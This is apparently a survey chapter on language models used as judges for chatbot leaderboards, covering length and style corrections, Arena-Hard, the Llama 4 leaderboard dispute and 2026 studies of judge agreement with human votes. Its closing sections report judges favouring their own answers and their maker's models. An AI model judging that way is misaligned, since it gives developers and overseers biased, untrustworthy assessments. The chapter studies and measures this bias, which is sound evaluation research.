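| Log-odds | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Part due to length | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Log-odds without that part | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Length-controlled win rate | 30.0% | 40.4% |

Correcting for length turned Snorkel-Mistral's six-point lead over Claude 3 Opus into a ten-point deficit. Most of the change came from a rise in Claude 3 Opus's score, because the judge had been marking down its answers for being short.

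The corrected ranking is also closer to Arena's. Across 38 generators, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, so a generator's typical distance from its Arena rank fell from about four places to about two. The improvement fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% when it was asked for more or less detail.

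The regression does not separate the reasons a longer answer won. If a generator's long answers win because they include a step that the baseline left out, $\phi$ captures that advantage along with any advantage from padding, and the correction removes both. The higher correlation with Arena suggests that the judge had been giving length too much weight, but it does not suggest that the right weight is zero.

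### Arena-Hard: choosing prompts that separate generators

Many ordinary prompts are too easy to reveal differences between good generators. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) therefore built Arena-Hard from the most demanding questions people had asked on Arena. They started with 200,000 prompts, removed duplicates, longer conversations and text not in English, and sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it had, such as specificity, complexity and the need for technical accuracy. The researchers dropped prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged fewer than five. They then picked 250 of the more than 500 remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each.

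Game development and mathematical proofs scored well, while "Flirty Texting Strategies" did not. Arena-Hard therefore mainly tests technical problem-solving, although Arena's visitors also want help with other things. The researchers checked the points against the majority opinion of three other language models, without any human checks, and the two matched 85.6% of the time on 200 prompts.

The judge, again GPT-4 Turbo, first writes its own answer to the prompt. It then compares the generator's answer with one from an early GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It judges each pair in both orders, which makes 1,000 judgments per generator.

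Li and colleagues evaluated the leaderboard by its separability, the share of generator pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. They also defined a stricter measure of agreement with Arena, which scores a pair 1 if both leaderboards confidently rank it in the same order, −1 if they confidently rank it in opposite orders, and 0 if either cannot separate it. The table gives the results for 20 leading generators of April 2024.

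| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Confident agreement with Arena | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Spearman correlation with Arena | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The three correlations are nearly the same, but MT-Bench could separate fewer than a quarter of the pairs, so a developer usually couldn't use it to tell whether this week's version is better than last week's.

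Arena separates 85.8% of pairs, so no agreement figure averaged over all pairs could be higher than that. The published 90.9% must therefore leave some pairs out, probably those that Arena's votes cannot separate. If so, MT-Bench put nearly every pair it could separate in the same order as Arena, and its low score comes from wide error bars.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval has a correlation of 0.92 here, lower than the 0.98 in the test by Dubois and colleagues, probably because these 20 generators were all fairly strong. Including weak generators raises the correlation, since any judge can rank them at the bottom.

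Choosing the prompts made a large difference. Li and colleagues repeated the procedure on a separate collection of conversations with ChatGPT and got a correlation of 0.92 with Arena, compared with 0.46 for 250 prompts picked at random from the same collection. The correlation also depended on the judge: with the same Arena-Hard prompts, it was 0.95 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.77 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 for Llama 3 70B.

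### Style control

Arena has a correction of its own for human votes, called style control, and Li and colleagues applied the same idea to their judge. It adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(\xi_i - \xi_j + \beta \cdot (\text{style}_i - \text{style}_j)\big)$$

Style here means four measures: the answer's length and the density of its headers, bold text and lists. The fit estimates a weight $\beta$ for each, and the scores $\xi$ then rank the generators as if their answers had the same length and formatting.

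The best-known claim about Arena-Hard, a 98.6% correlation with human preferences, depends on this correction. The correlation is 93.2% with Arena's ordinary English ranking and 96.7% with the votes on hard English prompts only. It reaches 98.6% when the researchers apply style control to both the judge's verdicts and the votes. The 98.6% figure therefore measures agreement with an estimate of what people would choose if style were equal, rather than with their actual choices.

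The correction may also go too far. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B for more detail, its Arena-Hard score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. Style control removed the advantage, leaving 39.8 for the detailed answers and 41.7 for the normal ones. But when they asked the same model for more formatting, its uncorrected score hardly changed (44.9) and its corrected score fell to 34.9. The instruction may have made the answers worse in some way that the formatting had hidden, or the correction may have subtracted more than the judge had added.

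### Whether liking style is a mistake

Both corrections treat length and formatting as distractions, but people like them too, as the personalization study of November 2026 found for length. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier research in which rich formatting and fake references swayed people as well as judges. A preference for formatting can be reasonable, since a numbered list can make instructions easier to follow. But a reader who trusts an invented reference is making a mistake, and would presumably change their vote on learning it was fake.

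When Arena introduced its factuality ranking, it said that rewarding style "is not an incorrect thing to do", because a chatbot has to communicate well. That is a reasonable defence of human votes, but a language model that stands in for human judges should also give style only as much weight as they do. Several studies have found models that give it much more.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by reasoning models, which work through a task before they answer, with stories by ordinary models. People preferred the reasoning model's story 55.2% of the time, while the judge preferred it in 59 of 60 pairs. The researchers linked part of this gap to surface style. The judge had agreed well with people in the setting where its designers first tested it, but that agreement did not hold for these newer stories.

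*Auditing the Judge*, a study from Microsoft and Yonsei University, looked for such gaps systematically. The researchers collected 1,830 cases in which people unanimously disagreed with a judge, and used them to find features that judges overvalue. They then took cases in which judge and people had agreed, rewrote an answer to add one of the features, and checked whether the judge changed its verdict. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) gives the average reversal rates from the November 2026 preprint:

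| Feature added to the answer | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

The 28.6% is for lists alone, and the average over all five features is about 16%. Lists swayed GPT-4o more than the average judge, reversing 39.4% of its verdicts. In a separate test, changing an answer's length reversed 36.6% of GPT-4o's verdicts. A reversal is an error only if people would have kept their original choice after reading the rewritten answer, and some might have preferred the list. But the features came from cases where the judge and people disagreed, so people probably value them less than the judge does. A regression that subtracts the estimated effects corrected only about 31.8% of the shifts.

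### Sarcastic answers and wrong ones

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, examined what Arena-Hard's judge was rewarding by asking it for separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, as well as an overall one. Across generators, and with four different judges, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with the style score, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness.

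A correlation that high does not prove that style drove the verdict. The judge's overall verdict might instead have influenced its rating for "style", the vaguest of the five headings. The second experiment is better evidence because it changed the answers themselves. The researchers took all the answers from the best-scoring generator in their set, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, altered them in one way at a time, and had GPT-4o mini judge them.

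| Change to every answer | Fall in the Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

By this measure, the judge penalizes a generator about seven times as much for an irritating tone as for an important factual error in every answer. No people rated the altered answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the judge's weighting differs from a typical voter's. People might well have disliked the sarcasm too, and many would have missed a single wrong fact. The experiment does show that the judge's weighting is poor for a developer who cares about accuracy.

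There is a little evidence that they do differ. Feuer and colleagues compared rankings of eight leading models with HELM and LiveBench, two test collections whose questions have known answers. The rankings from Arena's votes had a correlation of 0.68 with HELM and 0.65 with LiveBench, while Arena-Hard's had only 0.40 and 0.51. Eight models are too few for much confidence in the gap.

Another of their results shows more clearly how developers who look only at the judge's score could overestimate a model's improvement. Training one small model on preference data more than doubled its Arena-Hard score, from 18.0 to 40.8. But its score on tests of world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8, while instruction following rose by 1.9 points and safety by 5.0.

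Newer judges still respond to formatting. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges and found style biases between 0.10 and 0.76, mostly in favour of formatted text over plain prose, while position bias was at most 0.04. The Llama and Gemini judges preferred longer answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral on length, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards shorter answers. A length correction fitted to one judge could therefore make another worse. All five still preferred complete answers to truncated ones at least 88% of the time.

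These corrections address biases that someone has already identified. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes adjusting the judge's probabilities across many groups of comparisons at once, including groups that nobody has named. The method works from a numerical representation of the answers, and its guarantee covers only biases that show up in that representation.

### Private tests and the Llama 4 episode

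Every correction so far takes Arena's votes as the standard. Many people came to doubt that standard in April 2025, after Meta announced its Llama 4 models with a very high Arena score. The votes behind the score were genuine, but they were for an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was different from the version people could download.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, published later that month, found 27 private Meta variants on Arena in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. Its researchers, several of them at Cohere, a company that competes on the same leaderboard, objected that a developer could test many variants and publish only the best score. Every score includes some luck. If $\hat\beta_k$ is the measured score of variant $k$, then

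$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N)\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\hat\beta_k\big]$$

even when all $N$ variants are identical. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them.

Arena replied that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but it supports the researchers' point that a developer who can pick the higher score benefits from noise. The margins of error were about 21 points either way. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

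The paper's simulations gave larger gains, of 50 or 100 points in different passages. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. It also argued that a benchmark is meant to find a developer's best model. That argument answers part of the complaint, because some variants really are better. Two different versions of a larger model that Cohere submitted scored 1097 and 1059. But a variant can also be better only at pleasing Arena's visitors, which new votes from the same visitors will not reveal.

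*The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena give different figures for open models' access to data mainly because they define "open" differently. The paper estimated that fully open-source models had received 8.9% of Arena's data, and Arena countered that open models made up 40.9%. Arena's figure includes models like Llama, whose weights are public but whose training data are not. The paper counts those separately, at 29.7%, so its total for both groups is 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data.

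It is harder to tell whether the data help. Raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that those wins were decided by a language model, not by people. Given what Feuer and colleagues found about that judge, some of the gain may come from style.

Arena said any developer could test privately under a policy it had published in March 2024. It promised to state the policy more clearly and to mark retired models. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, Arena would also label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in.

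### What voters miss

Even with equal access for every developer, votes favor some qualities that voters might not endorse. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) had three language models grade about 31,000 pairs of answers from Arena and Anthropic's HH dataset. All three rated the answers people preferred as more agreeable on average. The graders often disagreed about individual answers (their kappas were between 0.29 and 0.41), so this is evidence of a general tendency but weak evidence about any particular vote.

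Factual errors are another weakness, because few voters look anything up. In July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that combines votes with automatic fact-checking. Arena takes a random sample of battles, extracts each claim that a web search could verify, and has search agents estimate the probability that it is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win. One set of Bradley–Terry scores is then fitted to both kinds of result by minimising, apart from a small penalty,

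$$(1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{votes}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}}$$

where each $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the scores predict that kind of result. The default weight $w$ is 25%.

In about 130,000 text battles, 87% of the claims were true. As the weight on facts increases, OpenAI and Grok models rise or stay level, while Anthropic and Google models fall or stay level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 drop sharply. Across models, factuality correlates positively but weakly with votes. This is compatible with the personalization study, in which accuracy swayed people much less once both answers were fairly accurate.

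The factual comparison is biased in the opposite direction from the voters. It averages over claims, so an answer with one safe claim beats an answer with twenty claims, one of them doubtful. An answer that makes no claims ties with a truthful one and beats a false one. Arena relies on the votes to penalise unhelpful answers, so the ranking depends on the choice of 25%. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), the adjustment is off by default, and visitors can turn it on in the leaderboard's filters.

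## Arena votes judged again in 2026: single verdicts and whole rankings

Judges often disagree with people about which of two answers is better, yet leaderboards built from their verdicts, such as Arena-Hard, rank chatbots in nearly the same order as Arena does. The usual explanation is that a judge's errors are mostly random and cancel out over hundreds of prompts. If that is right, a developer can use a judge to choose between two chatbots even when its individual verdicts are unreliable. A study of Arena's own battles in November 2026 found that this worked for some judges and failed badly for another.

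### Judges that rank well

The hopeful view rests mainly on two large tests. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) had judges score 63 generators' answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts. Ten language models each judged in four ways: with a score from 0 to 100, with one of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", by the probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the response was good, and by comparison with an early GPT-4's answer. Eight reward models also scored the answers, for a total of 48 judges and 1.5 million scores. The researchers combined each judge's scores into a ranking of the generators and compared it with Arena's ranking on hard English prompts.

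The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B with the five labels, had a Kendall correlation of 0.83 with Arena, so it put more than 90% of generator pairs in Arena's order. A reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82, the same as GPT-4o. These figures slightly overstate agreement with Arena because each is a model's best result from several prompts and ways of combining scores. How a model was asked to judge mattered nearly as much as which model was used. Most models ranked generators better when they graded answers one at a time than when they compared them with GPT-4's, though GPT-4o was an exception.

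*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges on 18 generators. The table gives the Spearman correlation with Arena for six of the judges when each picked the better of two answers.

| Judge | AlpacaEval prompts | Arena-Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.90 | 0.93 |
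| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.13 | 0.28 |

Qwen2.5-72B, the best judge in the first test, did poorly here on AlpacaEval's prompts. Small changes to the procedure also had large effects. When Llama 3.1 70B graded answers on a five-point scale instead of picking a winner, its correlation on AlpacaEval's prompts fell from 0.90 to 0.50. Weaker judges often gave nearly every answer the same grade, so average grades barely separated the generators. Gao and colleagues found that, for a fixed budget, using more prompts worked better than making more comparisons on each prompt.

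A judge's accuracy on single items poorly predicted how well its ranking matched the human one. Gao and colleagues ordered their judges once by how often they matched individual human choices, and again by how well their combined verdicts matched the human ranking. The two orders differed substantially, even when both were based on the same answers and the same human choices.

These high correlations also depend on including weak generators, as AlpacaEval's did. Gao and colleagues recalculated Kendall's tau using only closely matched pairs, leaving out any pair that Arena's own votes could not separate. For GPT-4o with AlpacaEval's prompts, tau fell by about 0.25 when the generators were about 40 Arena points apart. With a 40-point gap, people prefer the better generator about 56% of the time, and developers often want to detect differences of this size.

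### Random errors and bias

Suppose people prefer generator X to generator Y on 55% of items, and a judge agrees with them 60% of the time, with its errors falling at random. X then wins 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 51% of the judge's verdicts. The judge still ranks X first, but X's margin above 50% shrinks from five points to one.

A lead that small takes far more verdicts to establish. The 95% margin of error is about $0.98/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ verdicts, so a five-point margin requires about 384 human votes and a one-point margin requires about 9,600 verdicts from the judge. Judges are cheap enough that the developer may still be able to afford 25 times as many verdicts, but the developer also needs thousands of prompts.

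Now suppose the judge also has a constant bias of three points in favour of Y, perhaps because Y writes longer answers. X's share falls to 48%, and the judge ranks Y first. More verdicts only make the wrong result look more certain. In general, if people prefer X with probability $p$, the judge matches them with probability $a$, and its bias towards Y is $b$, then X's share of the verdicts, $q$, is given by

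$$q - 0.5 = (2a - 1)(p - 0.5) - b$$

With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.03$, the judge gets the order wrong whenever people prefer X less than 65% of the time. That is why Gera and colleagues argue that a judge's errors must be spread evenly across generators.

A judge can also rank generators wrongly when its error rates are the same for all of them. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) finds that such a judge's grades are enough to recover the correct ranking when it uses two grades, but not necessarily when it uses three or more. Suppose answers are bad (0), fair (1) or good (2). X's answers are 60% good and 40% bad, averaging 1.2, and Y's are all fair, averaging 1. A judge that grades good and bad answers correctly but mistakes half of the fair ones for good gives X an average of 1.2 and Y an average of 1.5, so it wrongly ranks Y higher. With only two grades, good and bad, a judge that accepts good answers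 more often than bad ones will favour the generator with the larger share of good answers, provided it grades enough answers from each.

But some judges do better than the random-error example suggests. Suppose that on every item, 60% of people prefer X's answer. A judge that always picks the more popular answer matches a single voter only 60% of the time, like the judge that errs at random, but it gives X every win and needs fewer verdicts than voters would. Gera and colleagues call a judge decisive when it widens the gap between strong and weak generators in this way. A developer who knows only how often a judge agrees with single votes cannot tell which of these judges they have.

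### Five judges and 4,000 battles

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested the hopeful claim on battles with recorded human votes. They preregistered the study, fixing their predictions, prompt and analysis before collecting the verdicts they would use. They predicted that judges would agree poorly with single votes (a median kappa below 0.6) but rank generators well (a median Kendall correlation above 0.8).

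The battles came from a public collection of 135,634 battles recorded between April and July 2025. Han and Kim kept conversations that had one request and a vote for one of the two answers, then selected nine generators and 33 pairs of them. The main results use 4,000 battles, about 120 per pair. Five models judged each battle with the answers in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. All the judging cost about $157.

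The table adds two figures calculated from the published results. The first is how often a judge matched the voter when it picked a winner, assuming that the left and right answers each won half the votes. The second is how many of the 36 pairs of generators the judge's ranking put in the wrong order.

| Judge | Kappa | Matches the voter, judge's ties left out | Kendall correlation | Pairs in the wrong order |
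|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 70% | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 69% | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 64% | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 63% | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 54% | 0.17 | 15 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | – | 0.78 | 4 |

The median kappa was 0.22, as low as predicted, but the median correlation was only 0.67, so the prediction about rankings failed. Leaving out GPT-6 Luna raises the median correlation to 0.78, which is still below the threshold. Results for English and other languages were similar.

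Part of the low kappa comes from ties. The voters in this sample always chose a winner, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement, and the judges declared ties 12% to 22% of the time. Even without ties, these judges matched people much less often than GPT-4 did on MT-Bench (85%). A likely reason is that the nine generators were all strong models from 2025, whereas MT-Bench included the very weak LLaMA-13B.

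The two largest models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, matched the voters less well than the cheap Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite. Luna's result calls for caution because Han and Kim could not tell whether it came from the model or the setting. They ran Luna with reasoning turned off, while Opus and Sonnet reasoned a little before each verdict.

### Errors that favour particular companies

Nine generators are too few to tell from a correlation whether a judge's errors are random. Han and Kim calculated that random errors, at each judge's observed rate, could have produced any of the five correlations. They therefore measured how much more often each judge favoured a company's models than voters did. The figures below are in percentage points and count a tie as half a win.

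| Judge | Google | OpenAI | Alibaba | Mistral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Places in the voters' ranking* | *1, 4* | *2, 3* | *5* | *6* | *7, 8, 9* |
| Flash-Lite (Google) | +15.5 | +12.5 | −6.2 | −10.5 | −11.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | +12.6 | +9.9 | −3.2 | −6.6 | −10.4 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | +9.1 | +0.2 | −16.9 | −15.4 | +7.2 |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | +8.1 | −1.9 | −19.0 | −15.9 | +10.1 |
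| Luna (OpenAI) | −11.4 | −7.4 | −14.5 | −12.5 | +24.5 |

These errors are not random, and they help explain why some judges ranked the generators so much better than others. Flash-Lite and Haiku favoured the companies whose models voters liked and marked down the rest, so their errors widened the gaps between models without changing the voters' order much. Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's models, which voters put in the last three places. Opus and Sonnet also favoured them, but less strongly, and both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters ranked it seventh.

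Flash-Lite's preference for Google may be favouritism, but Haiku, an Anthropic model, had almost the same pattern, so both may simply be decisive judges that tend to agree with the voters. If Flash-Lite does favour Google, that did little harm here because Google's models were popular anyway. It could do more harm in a comparison where Google's models were among the weakest.

### Real differences that judges missed

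A developer usually wants to know whether one generator is better than another, so Han and Kim also checked each judge's conclusions pair by pair. Voters preferred one generator by a statistically significant margin in 23 of the 33 pairs. With about 120 votes per pair, a lead has to be roughly nine percentage points to be significant.

| Judge | Right conclusion | Wrong conclusion | No clear conclusion |
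|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Flash-Lite | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority of the five | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 17 | 2 | 4 |
| Opus 5.5 | 15 | 2 | 6 |
| Luna | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Opus 5.5 reached a conclusion on 17 of the 23 pairs and was right on 15. The six pairs without a conclusion are false negatives. Including the two it got backwards, Opus missed 8 of the 23 differences that voters detected. A developer who replaced the less popular generator in a pair with the more popular one, and relied on Opus to compare them, would have had about a one in three chance of missing the improvement. One or two of the voters' leads could be due to chance, since 33 pairs were compared, but chance cannot account for all eight misses.

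More verdicts would probably not have helped much. Han and Kim repeatedly drew 25, 50 or 100 battles from each pair, with replacement, and looked for the smallest number at which the judge favored the same model as the voters at least 95% of the time. Opus fell short of 95% at all three sizes on eight pairs, Sonnet on six and Luna on 16. On those pairs, the judge's win rate was either on the wrong side of 50% or too close to it.

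Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs, while human votes needed 50 or more on eight of them. A good judge's verdict can therefore carry more information than one person's vote, as in the example of the judge that always picks the popular answer. Choosing the right judge thus mattered more than collecting more verdicts. Han and Kim suggest using a small set of human votes to choose a judge for the task, although there is a proven limit on how far a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed.

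### Asking a second judge

People without human votes often check a conclusion by repeating the comparison with a judge from another company. To test this method, Han and Kim used the three cheap judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and counted a conclusion as confirmed only if two judges reached it.

| Judges | Conclusions on the 23 pairs | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 23 | 22 |
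| Flash-Lite alone | 23 | 22 |
| Luna alone | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | 8 | 7 |

On average, 90% of the confirmed conclusions were right, compared with 80% of those from a single judge. The difference is statistically significant, but it comes entirely from Luna. Combining Haiku and Flash-Lite made no difference, because they agreed on every pair, including the one they both got wrong. Adding Haiku to Luna removed six of Luna's seven wrong conclusions, but left 15 of the 23 pairs without a conclusion. Someone who started with Haiku and required Luna to agree would have lost 15 correct conclusions and kept Haiku's only wrong one.

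A developer cannot see any of this without human votes. Two judges that agree may both be good, or one may be poor and happen to agree this time. Frequent disagreement is more informative because it shows that at least one judge differs from people, though not which one.

(Han and Kim had planned to include a sixth judge, an open-weight model. They dropped it for lack of a hosting account, after seeing the results for the three Anthropic judges. With three judges left in this test and only one of them poor, the size of the gain depends heavily on that one.)

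### Voter noise and shared bias

The three cheap judges all picked a winner in 2,351 battles, and all three disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of them. If their disagreements were independent, this would have happened in only 3.5%. Each battle has only one vote, so the difference could come from unusual votes as well as from a bias the judges share.

Suppose 70% of people would prefer answer A in every battle, and three perfect judges always choose A. All three judges would disagree with a randomly chosen voter in the same 30% of battles, even though they share no bias. If their disagreements were independent, all three would disagree in only 2.7% (0.3³) of battles. To distinguish an unusual voter from a mistake the judges share, researchers would need several votes on the same pair of answers.

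Han and Kim found signs that voter noise explains much of the overlap. Averaging over all the battles for a pair of generators removes most of this noise, and the three judges then shared only one wrong conclusion among 23. All three also disagreed with the voter less often when the generators were further apart.

The same problem affects an analysis that Arena published in September 2026. Its main finding is that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do, perhaps partly because they are familiar with their own style. According to Han and Kim, the analysis covered twelve judges and 1,460 English battles from 2026, including some in which a judge had written one of the answers. The judges agreed with one another far more often than with the voter. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

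That number has at least two explanations, and one vote per battle isn't enough to tell them apart. The panel might always pick the more popular answer, with people split about 61 to 39 on a typical battle, in which case no judge could do better. Or people might be split 75 to 25, with the panel picking the more popular answer in 71% of battles and the less popular one in 29% (0.71 × 0.75 + 0.29 × 0.25 ≈ 0.61). In that case, even a unanimous panel would often be wrong about what people like.

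### What a panel adds

Questions with accepted answers avoid the problem of unusual voters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges on 1,000 items where they had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item.

The average correlation between two judges' errors, $\phi$, was 0.391. A standard formula turns this into the number of independent judges that the panel of $k$ judges is worth:

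$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can't exceed $1/\phi$, about 2.6 here, for any $k$. The judges tended to make the same type of mistake. In half of the errors on the 51 items, they reported a contradiction that the accepted answer did not contain. Some accepted answers may be wrong, so the judges could share slightly fewer errors than it appears. Han and Kim note that the best single judge did at least as well as the whole panel, which matches their own result for the majority of five.

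A majority can be worse than useless when one judge knows something the others don't. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, give an example with three answers to a coding question. Answer A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a subtle fatal bug, and C is incomplete. One judge is a coding expert and two are generalists, with these Bradley–Terry scores:

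| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding expert | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Each generalist | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 |

The expert prefers A to B 62% of the time, but each generalist prefers A only 15% of the time. When equal numbers of verdicts from each judge are pooled, A wins 31% of them, so the panel ranks B, the broken code, first. Collecting more verdicts increases the statistical confidence in that ranking.

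Yu and colleagues propose fitting each judge's preferences separately. The log-odds that judge $k$ prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ are

$$\gamma_k(\mu_i - \mu_j) + U_k \cdot (V_i - V_j)$$

Here $\mu$ holds the consensus scores and $\gamma_k$ is how strongly judge $k$ follows them. The second term describes tastes outside the consensus: $V$ places each answer on one or more scales, such as polish against correctness, and $U_k$ is the weight judge $k$ gives each scale. In the coding example, the model shows that one judge disagrees with the other two about A and B. Its consensus still puts B first because two of the three judges do, so someone has to know which judge is the expert.

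### Data-science reports

The direction of a judge's bias can also change with the task. Arena-Hard's judge was very sensitive to style, but on long data-science reports people give more weight to presentation than judges do. For *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a site where users submit a dataset and a question, and two unnamed models each write code, analyse the data and produce a report. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. The researchers then had three judges compare 500 of the same pairs.

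| Judge | Agreement with the user's vote | Spearman correlation with the users' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.2% | 0.64 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 66.6% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.2% | 0.46 |

The judges agreed with single votes about equally often, but none produced a ranking of the 12 models that closely matched the users' ranking. Each model appeared only about 83 times in these 500 pairs, so some of the mismatch is noise. The differences between the three correlations could easily be due to chance.

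But the disagreements also had a pattern. When one report had more figures, users chose it 69.7% of the time and the judges 56.7% on average. Users also favoured longer reports more strongly than the judges did. The judges more often favoured analyses that used more tools and produced more files, and their explanations stressed checks on the results and statistical support. A model that draws good charts will therefore tend to rank lower with these judges than with users, however many pairs they compare.

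In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in only 40.5% of these pairs, while the three judges chose it in 68% to 78%. Because the judges had also decided which report was more correct, they were partly following their own opinion. In one case, a user preferred a survival analysis (a study of the time until an event happens) with stronger charts. All three judges chose the other report, and two praised it for properly handling subjects whose outcome was still unknown when the data ended.

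Han and Kim suggest that Opus and Sonnet may have matched Arena's voters less well than cheaper models did for a similar reason. Larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, though Han and Kim did not test this. If so, Haiku would be better for predicting Arena visitors' votes, but Opus might still be better for finding the more accurate chatbot.

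## Judges that favour familiar text and their own

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text more than the text's quality warrants. Some judges in the November 2026 Arena study overrated models from their own maker, and Arena's analysis of twelve judges found that they picked their own answers more often than people picked those same answers. One proposed cause is that a judge, being a language model, can easily predict text in its own style. If judges favour predictable text, their verdicts are partly likelihood scores and have some of the same faults.

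### Self-preference and human votes

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for self-preference in a collection of 33,000 early Arena battles. Eight of the models that had taken part also acted as judges. The bias of a judge is how much more often it agrees with voters who chose its own answer than with voters who chose the rival's:

$$\text{bias} = P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{voter picks judge's}) - P(\text{judge picks rival} \mid \text{voter picks rival})$$

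GPT-4 had the largest bias of the eight, at 0.52.

| | GPT-4 picks its own answer | GPT-4 picks the rival's | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter picks GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 | 94.5% |
| Voter picks the rival's | 160 | 118 | 42.5% |

In one battle, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave only a list, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects. The voter preferred the list, but GPT-4, as judge, chose its own answer.

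The same counts also support a much milder conclusion, since GPT-4 picked its own answer in 89.9% of these battles and voters picked it in 87.6%. That difference is too large to be chance, but it is only about two percentage points. The bias figure is high mainly because GPT-4 was far stronger than its rivals. Suppose 88% of people prefer GPT-4's answer in every battle. A second voter would then agree with 88% of the votes for GPT-4 and 12% of the votes for its rivals, which gives a bias of 0.76 without any favouritism. In real battles that share varies, so a second voter's bias would be lower, but until it is known, nobody can say how much of the 0.52 is favouritism.

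*UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers on Arena-Hard with other judges' ratings, and found differences from −38% to +90%. Three of the weaker models rated their own answers lower than other judges did.

### Higher grades for probable text

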